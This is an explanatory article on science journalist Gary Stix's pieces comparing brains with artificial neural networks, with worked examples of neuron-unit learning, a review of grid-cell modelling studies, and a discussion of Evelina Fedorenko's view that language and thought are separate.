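# Gary Stix's interviews on brains and artificial neural networks

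## Who Gary Stix is and which of his pieces compare brains with neural networks

Gary Stix is a science journalist who worked at *Scientific American* from June 1990 until he retired in 2025, and covered neuroscience there from about 2010. Some of his articles and blog posts bear on the old comparison between the brain and artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. These networks learn by changing the weights. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, led to the chatbots and image generators of the 2020s. Stix mostly left the comparing to neuroscientists and AI researchers, so readers have to keep track of whose opinion is whose.

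He earned a journalism degree at New York University and then, according to World Science Festival's *Gary Stix*, spent three years at *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. At *Scientific American* he first covered technology. In a 2025 podcast episode, Scientific American's *The Past 35 Years of Science and Technology*, he recalled stories on the early Internet, maglev trains and designer concrete, and a column on intellectual property. In two articles closer to neuroscience, he asked whether drugs can make a healthy person think better and whether anyone could ever upload a brain into a computer. His answer to both was largely no. He took on the neuroscience beat around 2010. By 2012 he also had a blog, "Talking back", because he had more to say at editorial meetings than there was time for, according to the launch notice, Scientific American's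 *Welcome Talking back the newest blog at #SciAmBlogs*.

### The pieces, by date

Stix wrote about neural networks long before he wrote about the brain. In December 1994 he wrote a short news article, *Bad Apple Picker*, on whether a neural network could help a police force find its problem officers. Five later pieces under his byline compare the brain with neural networks, or with AI more broadly.

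- May 2011, event report. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence* is a blog post from a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with remarks by the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, the biologist Sydney Brenner, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky.
- December 2011, book review with an e-mail exchange. For Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, Stix read *Connectome* by Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist then at MIT, and wrote to Seung about brain uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer.
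- June 2016, short pointer. Stix (2016), in *Want to Know about Deep Learning and AI?*, used three sentences to send readers to a talk and an article by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.
- End of 2023, year-end round-up. In Scientific American's *2023's Mind-Bending Revelations in the Brain Sciences* (2023), Stix picked out a decoder from the University of Texas at Austin. It paired brain scans with a large language model (LLM), a large neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, and recovered the rough gist of stories that people heard in the scanner. He also described how Go players studied the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and took over moves that no human had played before.
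- October 2024, edited interview. Stix (2024), in *You Don't Need Words To Think*, questioned Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, about why handling language is not the same as thinking. The magazine printed it in March 2025 as "Thinking without Words".

Only the Fedorenko piece is a question-and-answer interview. The Seung post quotes two e-mailed replies inside a review, and the other three pieces contain no interview. There could be another Q&A among his articles of the later 2010s, but one is a low number for somebody who interviewed people so often. For 2013 alone, Scientific American lists a Q&A with the chemist who advised the television series *Breaking Bad* and an interview about treating depression with implanted electrodes. Around 2014 he wrote pieces featuring Michael Corballis, on how language and thought evolved, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers, on working memory.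 Those subjects are close to Fedorenko's, but Scientific American's summaries of the pieces don't mention neural networks.

A few other pieces are about AI but hardly discuss the brain. A 2020 note describes a curling robot that used deep reinforcement learning to improve by correcting its own errors, and won three of four games against strong South Korean teams. *Artificial Intelligentsia*, about believers in a future of smart machines, and a 2023 article on stopping AI from cloning voices are more relevant to the question of risk.

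### Whom he chose, and who is missing

Five of the seven researchers named in the symposium report, the review, the pointer and the interview worked at MIT. This is weak evidence that Stix preferred MIT researchers, because MIT picked the speakers for its own symposium and he only chose which of them to quote. The others each had new or forthcoming work. Seung's book was due within weeks, Bengio's article ran in the magazine's June issue, and Fedorenko had just co-written an overview of her findings in *Nature*. The list probably reflects a news editor's ordinary habits more than a search for the best judges of the question.

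Nobody in these pieces speaks as an employee of an AI company, so the engineers who build and train large networks never describe what they took from neuroscience or what they ignored. Nobody appears for work on AI safety either. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Bengio gets three sentences, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun do not appear. Stix also covered Gary Marcus, a psychologist well known as a critic of deep learning, around 2012, but the story Scientific American lists is about Marcus taking up the guitar in his late thirties.

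### Whose view an edited interview gives

Stix wrote the introduction to the Fedorenko interview and asked seven questions. The rest is Fedorenko's view, in edited form. In his questions, Stix raises no objections and mentions no living researcher who disagrees with her. He represents the opposing view with Bertrand Russell, who died in 1970 and held that some thoughts could not exist without language. The interview is therefore good evidence of Fedorenko's views but weak evidence of what others in her field think.

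Versions of the same interview can differ in who is making a claim. In the online text of October 2024, Stix wrote that "the jury is no longer out, in Fedorenko's view", and went on to say that language and thought are distinct. The text that goes with the print issue, Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think*, has a semicolon instead of a comma after "out", which may be only a copy editor's tidying. But "in Fedorenko's view" now applies only to what follows, so the claim that the matter is settled is in the magazine's own voice. MIT News went further in its notice of the interview. It quoted Stix's phrase about "distinct entities", a paraphrase of Fedorenko from his introduction, as something her research was demonstrating, and left out the qualifier.

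The later text also omits several passages from the online version of October 2024. The online version ends with Fedorenko comparing language models to the mouse and the macaque as research organisms, and remarking that scientists have far more access to the inside of a model than to the inside of a human brain. It also includes a sentence about neurosymbolic approaches, which combine a neural network with a system that works with explicit symbols and rules. These passages are among the most useful in the piece for anyone interested in brains and neural networks, so the online version is the one to cite.

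Stix's own opinions are easier to find in the blog posts, which ran under a notice that they reflect the author's views and not necessarily the magazine's. Reviewing *Connectome*, Stix called uploading "a seemingly absurd endeavor" and could not see why Seung hadn't condemned it, given the obstacles Seung himself had described. Seung still declined to condemn it. He replied that nobody can predict events so far ahead, that his opinion was no more likely to be correct than other people's, and that he preferred questions scientists can discuss. Stix repeated his flat rejection of uploading in the 2025 podcast, where he was the one answering questions.

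### One artificial unit, worked through

All of these pieces take for granted some idea of what a neural network does, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take a single unit with three inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant called the bias, which sets how readily the unit responds. Let the inputs be 1, 0 and 1, the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, and the bias −1. The output is

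1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.3

Suppose the right answer for these inputs is 1. The unit has fallen short by 0.7. A standard rule for correcting it is

change in a weight = learning rate × error × input

where the learning rate is a small number that the programmer picks to keep the steps short. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights whose input was 1 each rise by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07, to 0.57 and 0.87. The middle weight stays at −0.3, because its input was 0 and it had no part in the mistake. The bias behaves like a weight on an input that always equals 1, so it rises by 0.07 too, to −0.93. Given the same inputs again, the unit now produces

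0.57 + 0.87 − 0.93 = 0.51

which is still wrong, but less so. Each further correction removes 30 percent of whatever error remains, and after ten of them the output stands at about 0.98.

The rule comes from calculus. The unit's loss is half the squared error, ½(t − y)², where t is the target and y is the output. The slope of the loss with respect to a given weight is −(t − y) times the weight's input, and the rule moves the weight a short step down that slope. This is trivial with one example, but real training uses enormous numbers of examples whose corrections partly conflict, and the weights end up at values that compromise between them.

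A network joins many such units in layers, each passing its results to the next. Most units also apply a nonlinear step to the sum before passing it on, such as replacing any negative total with 0, which would leave the 0.3 here unchanged. This step is essential because a stack of layers that only multiplied and added could do nothing that a single layer cannot. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a "deep" network has many of them. Even experts often struggle to understand what happens in them. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, their units and connections often bear no "human-interpretable patterns".

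The training data give the right answer for the whole network but not for its hidden units, a problem that did not arise with a single unit. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error so that the weights can be corrected. If the unit above feeds its output of 0.3 into a second unit through a weight of 2, with no bias, the final output is 0.6. The target is 1, so the error is 0.4. A small rise in the hidden unit's output raises the final output by twice as much, so the hidden unit's share of the error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Its two active weights then each rise by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08. With more layers, backpropagation repeats this multiplication layer by layer, back towards the input.

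### What a biological neuron does instead

A nerve cell either fires or stays silent, rather than passing on a number like 0.3. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second runs along its fibre. The frequency and timing of these pulses carry the information. At most synapses, the small gaps between brain cells, the arriving pulse releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Learning also changes synapses chemically. For example, the receiving cell can add or remove the receptor molecules that bind those chemicals, so that the same pulse has a stronger or weaker effect.

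In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced this to an "all-or-none" unit and showed that a network of such units could perform simple logical calculations. Poggio, the neuroscientist who opened the 2011 symposium, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that they were in a sense describing "the very first artificial neural network". Modern units are in one respect less like neurons than the 1943 units were, because they pass on graded numbers instead of a yes or a no. One common reading treats the graded number as representing a cell's average firing rate, which leaves out the timing of individual pulses.

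It is uncertain how much else the simplification leaves out. One obstacle to uploading that Stix reported from Seung's book is that neurons may also communicate outside their synapses. If they do, a complete map of the connections would still be missing something, and a faithful copy might require simulating every atom in the brain, which Seung considered impossible for any foreseeable computer.

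A map of the human brain's connections is still a long way off. Stix said in the 2025 podcast that the human brain has 100 trillion connections, and that researchers had so far produced a wiring diagram of an insect's brain. The number of connections can be compared with the number of weights in a large network, although a weight is a single number and a synapse is a living chemical structure whose strength changes with use. Nobody can yet read the state of a person's synapses the way a programmer can print the three weights and the bias of the unit above.

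## How much deep learning owes to neuroscience

Few people dispute that artificial units began as a simplified description of nerve cells. Researchers disagree about how much neural networks have taken from the brain since then, and whether they should take more. Some think the study of the brain supplied the main ideas and that more neuroscience will improve the networks. Others think networks only slightly resemble the brain and that engineering now leads their development. Neuroscientists discuss both views. The *Neural networks* topic page of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, lists an essay on how ideas from the brain could help networks use less data and energy, and another arguing that AI's recent successes have diverged from neuroscience and probably will continue to.

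### The first view, as Stix reported it

In May 2011 Stix reported for Scientific American from an MIT symposium on the question "Whatever happened to AI?" Poggio called the problem of making an intelligent machine "wide open". Stix acknowledged some progress, such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show winner Watson. But he described a consensus that the field needed new basic research, and that computer scientists should work with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists on vision, planning, language and social intelligence.

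The other remarks he picked out have little to do with that plan. Brenner expected the problem of consciousness to disappear without being solved. Minsky asked why there were no robots to send in to fix Japan's damaged reactors. His answer was that robotics had gone wrong after the progress of the 1960s and 70s. The next day the roboticist Rodney Brooks said his company's machines were measuring radiation at Fukushima, which is useful but isn't repair. Chomsky objected to calling statistical language learning a success when it only approximates data and ignores the structure underneath. LLMs have since taken the statistical approach much further, but their fluency doesn't answer his objection, because he wanted an explanation of language.

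The symposium also promoted the Intelligence Initiative, a new MIT program joining AI, neuroscience and cognitive science. *Of minds and machines* (Hardesty and Trafton, 2011), MIT's own account, described the event as partly a launch party for the program. Poggio argued there that enthusiasm for AI returns about every 25 years and that the next wave was due, in part because of the computing power then available. He was right about the timing, since the first deep-learning products, for understanding speech, came out in 2012.

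Deep learning was already a business when Stix wrote about it himself in December 2015. In a short article for Scientific American, *Deep Learning Is the A.I. Breakthrough We've Been Waiting For*, he traced it to the old idea that computers would be smarter if they worked more like brains. He named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as its key figures but quoted none of them. In the 2016 piece pointing readers to Bengio's work, he called neural networks "brain-inspired technology". He didn't argue for that description in either piece.

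Bengio was more careful. Early in his Scientific American article, titled "Machines Who Learn" in print and "Springtime for AI" online, he warned that artificial networks "do not mimic precisely how actual neurons work" and rest on general mathematical principles. He still saw a reason to look at the brain, which he based on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning algorithm is best at every possible task. People nevertheless learn to play chess, build bridges and do AI research, none of which evolution prepared their ancestors for. Bengio inferred that human intelligence exploits general assumptions about the world, which engineers might borrow. This is a good argument that such assumptions exist, but a weaker one for turning to neuroscience, since engineers can also find useful assumptions by trial and error.

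He gave some examples of borrowing from neuroscience. In 2011 he and his colleagues trained deeper networks by changing what each unit computes, which made the units more like biological neurons. They also found that random noise in the signals during training, like the noise in the brain, helped networks recognize images and sounds. But the two factors he called crucial to deep learning's success came from outside neuroscience. They were graphics processors built for video games, which sped up computing about tenfold, and huge sets of labelled examples.

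The phrase "brain-inspired" may also mean less than it seems to. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast a "brain-inspired paradigm" with a logic-inspired one, in which people write the rules of inference by hand. On their account, the first paradigm is brain-inspired because a system learns its representations from data by modifying connections, an idea someone could accept without reading any neuroscience research.

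### The debt, step by step

After the all-or-none unit of McCulloch and Pitts, the next loan was the idea that learning changes connections. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, adjusted a weight on each connection according to whether its predictions were right. Quanta Magazine traces the perceptron's learning to Hebb, and this is fair as far as the general idea goes, but the rules differ. A simple version of Hebb's is

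change in a weight = learning rate × input × output

which contains no error. Suppose a unit has an input of 1, an output of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the right answer is 0. Hebb's rule raises the weight by 0.03, because the input and the output were active together. The error-correcting rule lowers it by 0.03, because the output was too high. So engineers took the idea of adjustable connections from psychology and supplied the correction themselves.

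The most specific idea that deep learning took from neuroscience came from vision research. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that signals pass through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details, starting with lines. Convolutional networks, which revived image recognition, use a simplified version of this layout. Their early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into ears or faces. They also apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so they can recognize a face that has moved a little. The brain has no obvious way to keep thousands of separate synapses identical, so even this design departs from the biology.

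The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, owes even less to neuroscience. Its inventors wanted a network they could train on many processors at once.

### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

Backpropagation, the method that made deep networks trainable, did not come directly from neuroscience either. But the brain must somehow solve the same problem of working out which connections contributed to an error. *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, an essay from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, illustrates this with the question of which synapses are to blame for a bad tennis shot.

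Backpropagation uses the weight on a hidden unit's outgoing connection to calculate that unit's share of the error, and a computer can look that weight up. A chemical synapse mostly carries signals one way, so in a brain the error would have to come back by another route. That route would need to have the same strength as the forward synapse and change along with it during learning, and nobody has shown that brains do this.

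Timing is another difficulty. An artificial network runs forwards, stores the activity of every unit, and then runs the errors backwards, while a brain receives signals continuously. Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of pulses. It would need some code for "too high" and "too low" that neighbouring neurons could distinguish from ordinary signals.

The brain could still reach similar solutions by a different rule. One candidate is predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of another, and each connection changes according to nearby activity and prediction errors. In *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024), a network that learned this way developed units resembling grid cells, neurons that help animals navigate, much as a conventionally trained network did. Predictive coding removes some of the difficulties, but its standard form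 still needs cells that signal errors, as well as return connections that match the forward ones.

### Cobb's objection

Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the McCulloch-Pitts framework, the starting point for comparing brains with artificial neural networks, was "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired like that. His example is a maggot neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the maggot stretches. Its firing rate therefore indicates the amount of stretch, whereas a McCulloch-Pitts unit could only output yes or no.

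The firing rate is a problem for the 1943 unit but much less of one for modern units, which pass on graded numbers. The objections about wiring and chemistry are harder to answer. Neuromodulators, for example, are slow-acting chemicals that spread widely and change how whole circuits behave, and the neurobiologist Mac Shine says you would have no idea where to put them in a neural network. A deep network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

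Cobb may well be right about all of this, but it doesn't follow that networks would improve if they were more like brains. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, thinks they would. In preliminary work from 2024, his team found that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. He also warns that too much biological detail uses up computing power and energy, and that researchers need to find the useful level of detail. This is modest support for the first view, and engineers have meanwhile made enormous progress with units that Poggio himself calls "caricatures".

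### The grid-cell study

Neuroscientists also use trained networks as models of the brain. Scientific American's *As Machines Get Smarter, Evidence Grows that They Learn Like Us*, republished from Quanta, reported that researchers inferred a "basic correspondence" between the learning algorithms of brains and networks from similarities in how the two behave. Grid cells became a test case for this kind of inference.

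A grid cell fires when an animal stands at any corner of an imaginary lattice of triangles covering the floor. Place cells, in a neighbouring region, fire at one or more spots. Several groups had trained artificial networks to track position from speed and direction of movement, a task called path integration, and reported that units like grid cells emerged. This suggested that brains have grid cells because they perform path integration.

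In 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to check whether learning to track position produces grid cells. Each network received a starting position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square and a series of velocities, and was trained to output its current position. The researchers varied the type of network, the training method and the form of the output, which could be a pair of coordinates or the activity of a set of artificial place cells. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored high enough on a standard measure of grid-like firing.

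The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those had grid-like units. The 10 percent figure probably overstates how often such units arise, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated their search around settings that had already produced grid cells.

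Grids depended on the form of the answer. They did not appear when the network reported coordinates, or when each artificial place cell had a simple bump of activity around its favourite spot. They needed a bump with a dip around it, which real place cells don't have. The reason is mathematical. Any pattern is a sum of waves, and in one dimension the strength with which a bump and dip favour each wave is

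strength = A × a × exp(−a²k²/2) − B × b × exp(−b²k²/2)

where A and a are the height and width of the bump, B and b those of the dip, and 2π/k is the distance between the wave's peaks. Let the bump have height 1 and width 1, and the dip height 0.5 and width 2. At k = 0, which means uniform activity, the two terms cancel. The strength is greatest, about 0.47, near k = 0.96, so the favoured pattern repeats every 6.5 units of distance. Without the dip, the strength is greatest at k = 0 and no pattern forms. If the modeller doubles both widths, the spacing doubles too. The trained networks behaved accordingly: the width that the programmer chose set the spacing of the grid.

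Even with a dip, the networks usually did not form grids. Within the range where theory predicted grids, one search of 1,086 runs produced a single network that did as well as the best-known recipe, and two more networks with the same settings but different random starts failed. When the team gave the artificial place cells several firing spots and varied widths, as real ones have, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared. Brains also have several sets of grid cells, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the next. Almost all the networks that formed grids had only one set.

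Later work has been more favorable to the original idea. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, concludes that an efficient code for position that also supports path integration is enough to produce grid cells. This disagrees with the 2022 paper less than it seems to, because that paper had already proposed extra requirements, such as resistance to errors and the capacity to represent a very large number of positions. The simpler claim that path integration alone produces grid cells has not held up.

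### What a close match shows

The 2022 paper also describes a puzzle that matters beyond navigation. In an earlier study, networks of this kind predicted activity in the mouse brain region that contains grid cells almost as well as activity in other mice's brains did. Yet the networks had few grid cells, all with the same spacing, and their place cells were unrealistic.

Schaeffer and colleagues are suspicious of the method used to compare networks with brains, which predicts each recording from a mouse as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. If the units vary in more independent ways, their weighted sums can match more patterns, so a network can fit the recordings better without working like a mouse's brain. Across the designs they tested, networks with more varied activity did fit better. They called this result preliminary, but two other groups found the same relationship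 in macaque vision and human hearing.

The same doubt applies to newer results. A November 2025 paper, summarized in Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, revisited the finding that activity in language models correlates strongly with that in the brain's language network. The paper's first author, Badr AlKhamissi, said the resemblance is "probably" growing as models improve, but that researchers aren't completely sure. A high correlation is evidence that two systems carry similar information, but it can't show that they compute it in the same way. Any system that finds ripe apples in photographs will need some representation of round red things, however it works.

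Shared mistakes are better evidence, since a system can do the task well without making them. In 2018, specially altered images reliably fooled convolutional networks, and many researchers took this as proof that deep learning was unlike biological vision. According to Antikythera's *Ourselves*, findings from 2022 showed that such images could fool the primate visual system in the same way and to the same degree. But even this likeness need not come from similar wiring, because the visual cortex, unlike a convolutional network, is shallow and full of return connections.

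A more demanding test is to predict something about the brain that nobody has yet observed. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, said of the grid-cell study that a network with many adjustable numbers can easily reproduce a known result, whereas researchers learn something from a new prediction whether it succeeds or fails. An older kind of grid-cell model, whose connections theorists specified by hand, passed this test by predicting that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states. Experiments confirmed this, even in sleeping animals.

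## Evelina Fedorenko on why handling language is not the same as thinking

Stix's one full interview on brains and neural networks is about the language network, a set of brain regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond when people understand or produce language. Evelina Fedorenko, who has spent about 15 years mapping it, told Stix that people don't think with this network, and that LLMs, which she uses as models of it, handle language well but think poorly. Her claim about people has held up fairly well, at least for adults, but the one about LLMs was out of date within two years.

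Stix asked Fedorenko how she came to the question, what her two kinds of evidence were, what language is for, and whether it makes humans special. He then asked how language and thought interact and what LLMs can teach neuroscientists, but he didn't ask about the risks of AI.

### A change of mind

Fedorenko trained in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, which holds that language evolved for thinking, and as a Harvard undergraduate in the early 2000s she initially found this convincing. Sentences are hierarchical, with words combining into phrases and phrases into sentences, and so is much complex thought. She guessed that a single brain region, perhaps in the left frontal cortex, handled every kind of hierarchical structure. Earlier researchers had claimed to find such a region, but she thought their methods were weak and expected to do better.

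She told Scientific American that no such region exists. The regions that work out structure in language are separate from those that do so in mathematics or music. In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, she said this was already clear by 2011. She had been looking for the opposite result, which makes her conclusion slightly more credible, although she has since built a career on it.

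### What people can do without language

Her older line of evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The most informative cases are people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to understand and produce language. If some kind of thinking needs language, they should fail at it. They can't follow spoken or written instructions, so researchers explain the tasks without words, as they do with infants and animals. The New York Times (2024) described one such puzzle, in which people with aphasia see that 123 goes with 321 and work out that 456 should go with 654.

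*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), the *Nature* article behind Stix's interview, collects many such cases. People with severe aphasia have solved mathematical problems, reasoned about logic and causes, planned, found their way around, and understood what somebody else believes. The studies are often small. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three patients who had lost most of their grammar. According to the summary in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), such patients could still do arithmetic with a hierarchical structure. In 2 × (3 + 4), for example, adding first gives the correct answer, 14, while ignoring the brackets gives 10.

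Three patients are enough to support Fedorenko's claim that these kinds of thinking are possible without language. Even one clear case establishes it, provided the testers measured the loss of language properly. But such cases can't show that language makes no difference to thinking. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that many people with aphasia reason worse on supposedly nonverbal tests. Some have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

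Fedorenko and her co-authors answer that the language network lies close to regions that support reasoning, so a large stroke can easily damage both. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain another finding that Lupyan and colleagues cite, that interfering with language makes it harder for people to learn rules and to attend to one feature at a time. Fedorenko and her co-authors respond to such results in *Nature* by saying that some behavioural effects can't be attributed to the language network with certainty. They also call the evidence that language assists thinking "complex and controversial", which seems right.

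Conversely, people can speak fluently even when their thinking is impaired. Those with Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language, and schizophrenia can impair reasoning while leaving language intact.

### What the scanner shows

The newer evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow and oxygen. Language regions sit in slightly different places in different people, so Fedorenko first locates them in each person with a short task called a localizer. A volunteer in the scanner reads or hears sentences and then a control, such as a list of nonsense words ("blunker", "stowlaf"). The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that person's language network. The same volunteer then does a sudoku, a logic puzzle or a memory task, and the researchers check whether those areas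 are active.

In dozens of studies, the brain's language network was nearly inactive during tasks that involved other kinds of thinking. Mathematics, logic and computer code engaged the multiple demand network, and reasoning about other people's minds engaged the theory of mind network. Fedorenko's lab has now scanned about 1,400 people. She told Quanta Magazine that the language network handles at most eight to ten words at a time, and responds as strongly to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence that makes sense.

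Murphy and Woolnough have criticized this research for relying too heavily on fMRI, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* There is also behavioural evidence that language and arithmetic are linked. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Nakai and Okanoya in which the structure of arithmetic expressions affected how people processed the structure of sentences, and vice versa. A scan that shows no activity in the language areas can't rule out a small contribution from language. But the patients with aphasia do well on many of the same tasks, and that evidence doesn't depend on fMRI.

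If people don't think with language, it needs some other use. Fedorenko called it a shortcut for telepathy, and said that languages are efficient at transmitting information. One sign of this is that they keep related words close together. Her *Nature* article uses the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas". Seven of its grammatical links join neighbouring words and three skip over one word, so the total distance is

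7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13

The total is 15 with Japanese word order, compared with 20 and 22 for two orders that are rare among the world's languages. This is good evidence that languages suit speakers and listeners, but a tool that suits communication could still be useful for thinking.

Chomsky rejected the communication view, and Watumull (2024) defended a Chomskyan alternative in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. Fedorenko and her co-authors give working definitions of language, as whatever lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and of thought, as knowledge of the world and reasoning over it, though Watumull complained that they never define either. He uses "language" to mean an abstract operation in the mind that combines elements into structures and creates thoughts, and he holds that logic reduces to language. On that view, a patient who can't understand a word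 but solves a logic puzzle is still using language, and it is hard to see what experiment could show otherwise.

### Growing up with language

A better objection is that people with aphasia had language for most of their lives before they lost it. Their abilities show that adults can think without language, but not that people could learn to think that way without it. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) made the similar point that brain imaging evidence of separate mechanisms doesn't show that language and thought developed separately.

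Deaf children who grow up without a sign language are the closest thing to a test of whether language helps build other thinking abilities. Lupyan and colleagues report that these children struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults with aphasia mostly keep the ability to understand others' beliefs, as one would expect if language helps to build it but is no longer needed afterwards. Brain scans of 12 deaf children who were first exposed to sign language up to seven years late also fit this explanation. A region that responds when people consider others' thoughts behaved more like that of younger children than that of native signers their own age.

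Fedorenko and her co-authors give two answers in *Nature*. The first is that the brain already separates language from reasoning by about the age of four. But a four-year-old has usually had years of language, and the researchers list the period from six months to three years as unknown because toddlers are hard to scan. Their stronger answer is that children deprived of language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build chains of causes, although some of these abilities come late.

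The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, with Fedorenko as senior author, accept in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) that late access to language delays social reasoning and that knowing number words predicts whether adults can represent exact numbers. Stix's headline, "You Don't Need Words to Think", is therefore safest to read as a claim about adults who learned words long ago.

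### Language models as a model organism

Fedorenko told Stix that LLMs are "basically the first model organism" for the neuroscience of language. Biologists study mice partly because they can run experiments on them that they can't run on people. Language researchers had no equivalent until recently, because only the human brain could handle language. Researchers may not deprive a child of language to see what happens, but they can train models on restricted input, or on speech instead of text, and check which version best matches human behaviour and brain responses.

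Entrants to the BabyLM competition already train models on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the range a child hears by age ten. One model scored 86 percent on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". People score 89 percent. This result counts against the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without specialized inborn knowledge, though the network may not learn the way a child does.

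The same method might help with the dispute over development. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without any language would struggle with analogies and with a sophisticated understanding of other minds. Even if they are right, the result would not transfer directly to people. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that LLMs make it more plausible that language transforms thought, but show only that it could, because humans doubtless learn many of the abstractions in language without its help.

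### Formal and functional competence

The interview's remark that LLMs are "not so good at thinking" is a short version of an argument in the paper by Mahowald and colleagues, which divides a language user's skills into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. A speaker uses it to write "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table," making the verb agree with "keys" even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people.

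Fedorenko and her coauthors wanted to keep readers from wrongly inferring that a system that writes well must also think well, or that a system that thinks badly must be a bad model of language. They judged that the LLMs of the time had nearly mastered formal competence in English but were uneven in functional competence. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three-digit ones.

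They expected that a model with both competences would need separate mechanisms for them, as the brain has. Engineers could build in the division, or it could emerge during training. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) took the first approach, using an LLM to translate ordinary sentences into a form that a separate reasoning program can use. Fedorenko told Stix that her group and others were doing similar work, connecting a language model to a symbolic problem-solver such as a maths app. She presented this mainly as a way to study how language and thought interact, and did not predict which design would prevail.

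### What reasoning models change

Her remark about weak thinking was fair for the models she named, "GPT-2 and its successors", but it no longer holds. Reasoning models are LLMs that developers train further, by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had previewed its first one only a month before the interview appeared. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science, including the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

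This doesn't refute Fedorenko's claim about people, which was never based on LLMs, but it does remove a supporting argument. She had told Stix that the models' weakness at thinking fitted her view that a language system alone doesn't make anyone think, and the models no longer have that weakness.

Joining a language model to a separate reasoner has fared less well than further training of a single network, which gives reasoning models much of their ability. LLMs do use calculators and proof checkers, but a checker only confirms a proof and doesn't supply the idea for it. Mahowald and colleagues were still partly right, since they doubted that predicting text would be enough, and developers did have to add another kind of training. They also allowed that separate mechanisms might emerge inside a single network.

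### Whether language and reasoning separate inside one network

Researchers can now look for that separation in language models. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi and three co-authors used Fedorenko's localizer to find the units in each model that responded more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Disabling those units damaged the models' language far more than disabling the same number of other units. A similar search for reasoning units gave mixed results.

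Hanna and colleagues searched five LLMs for circuits, which are small parts of a network that are enough to do a given task. They tested five formal and five functional tasks. The formal circuits shared few connections with the functional ones, but they also shared few with each other, so there was no single language network like the brain's. A second measure gave Fedorenko's view more support, because a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

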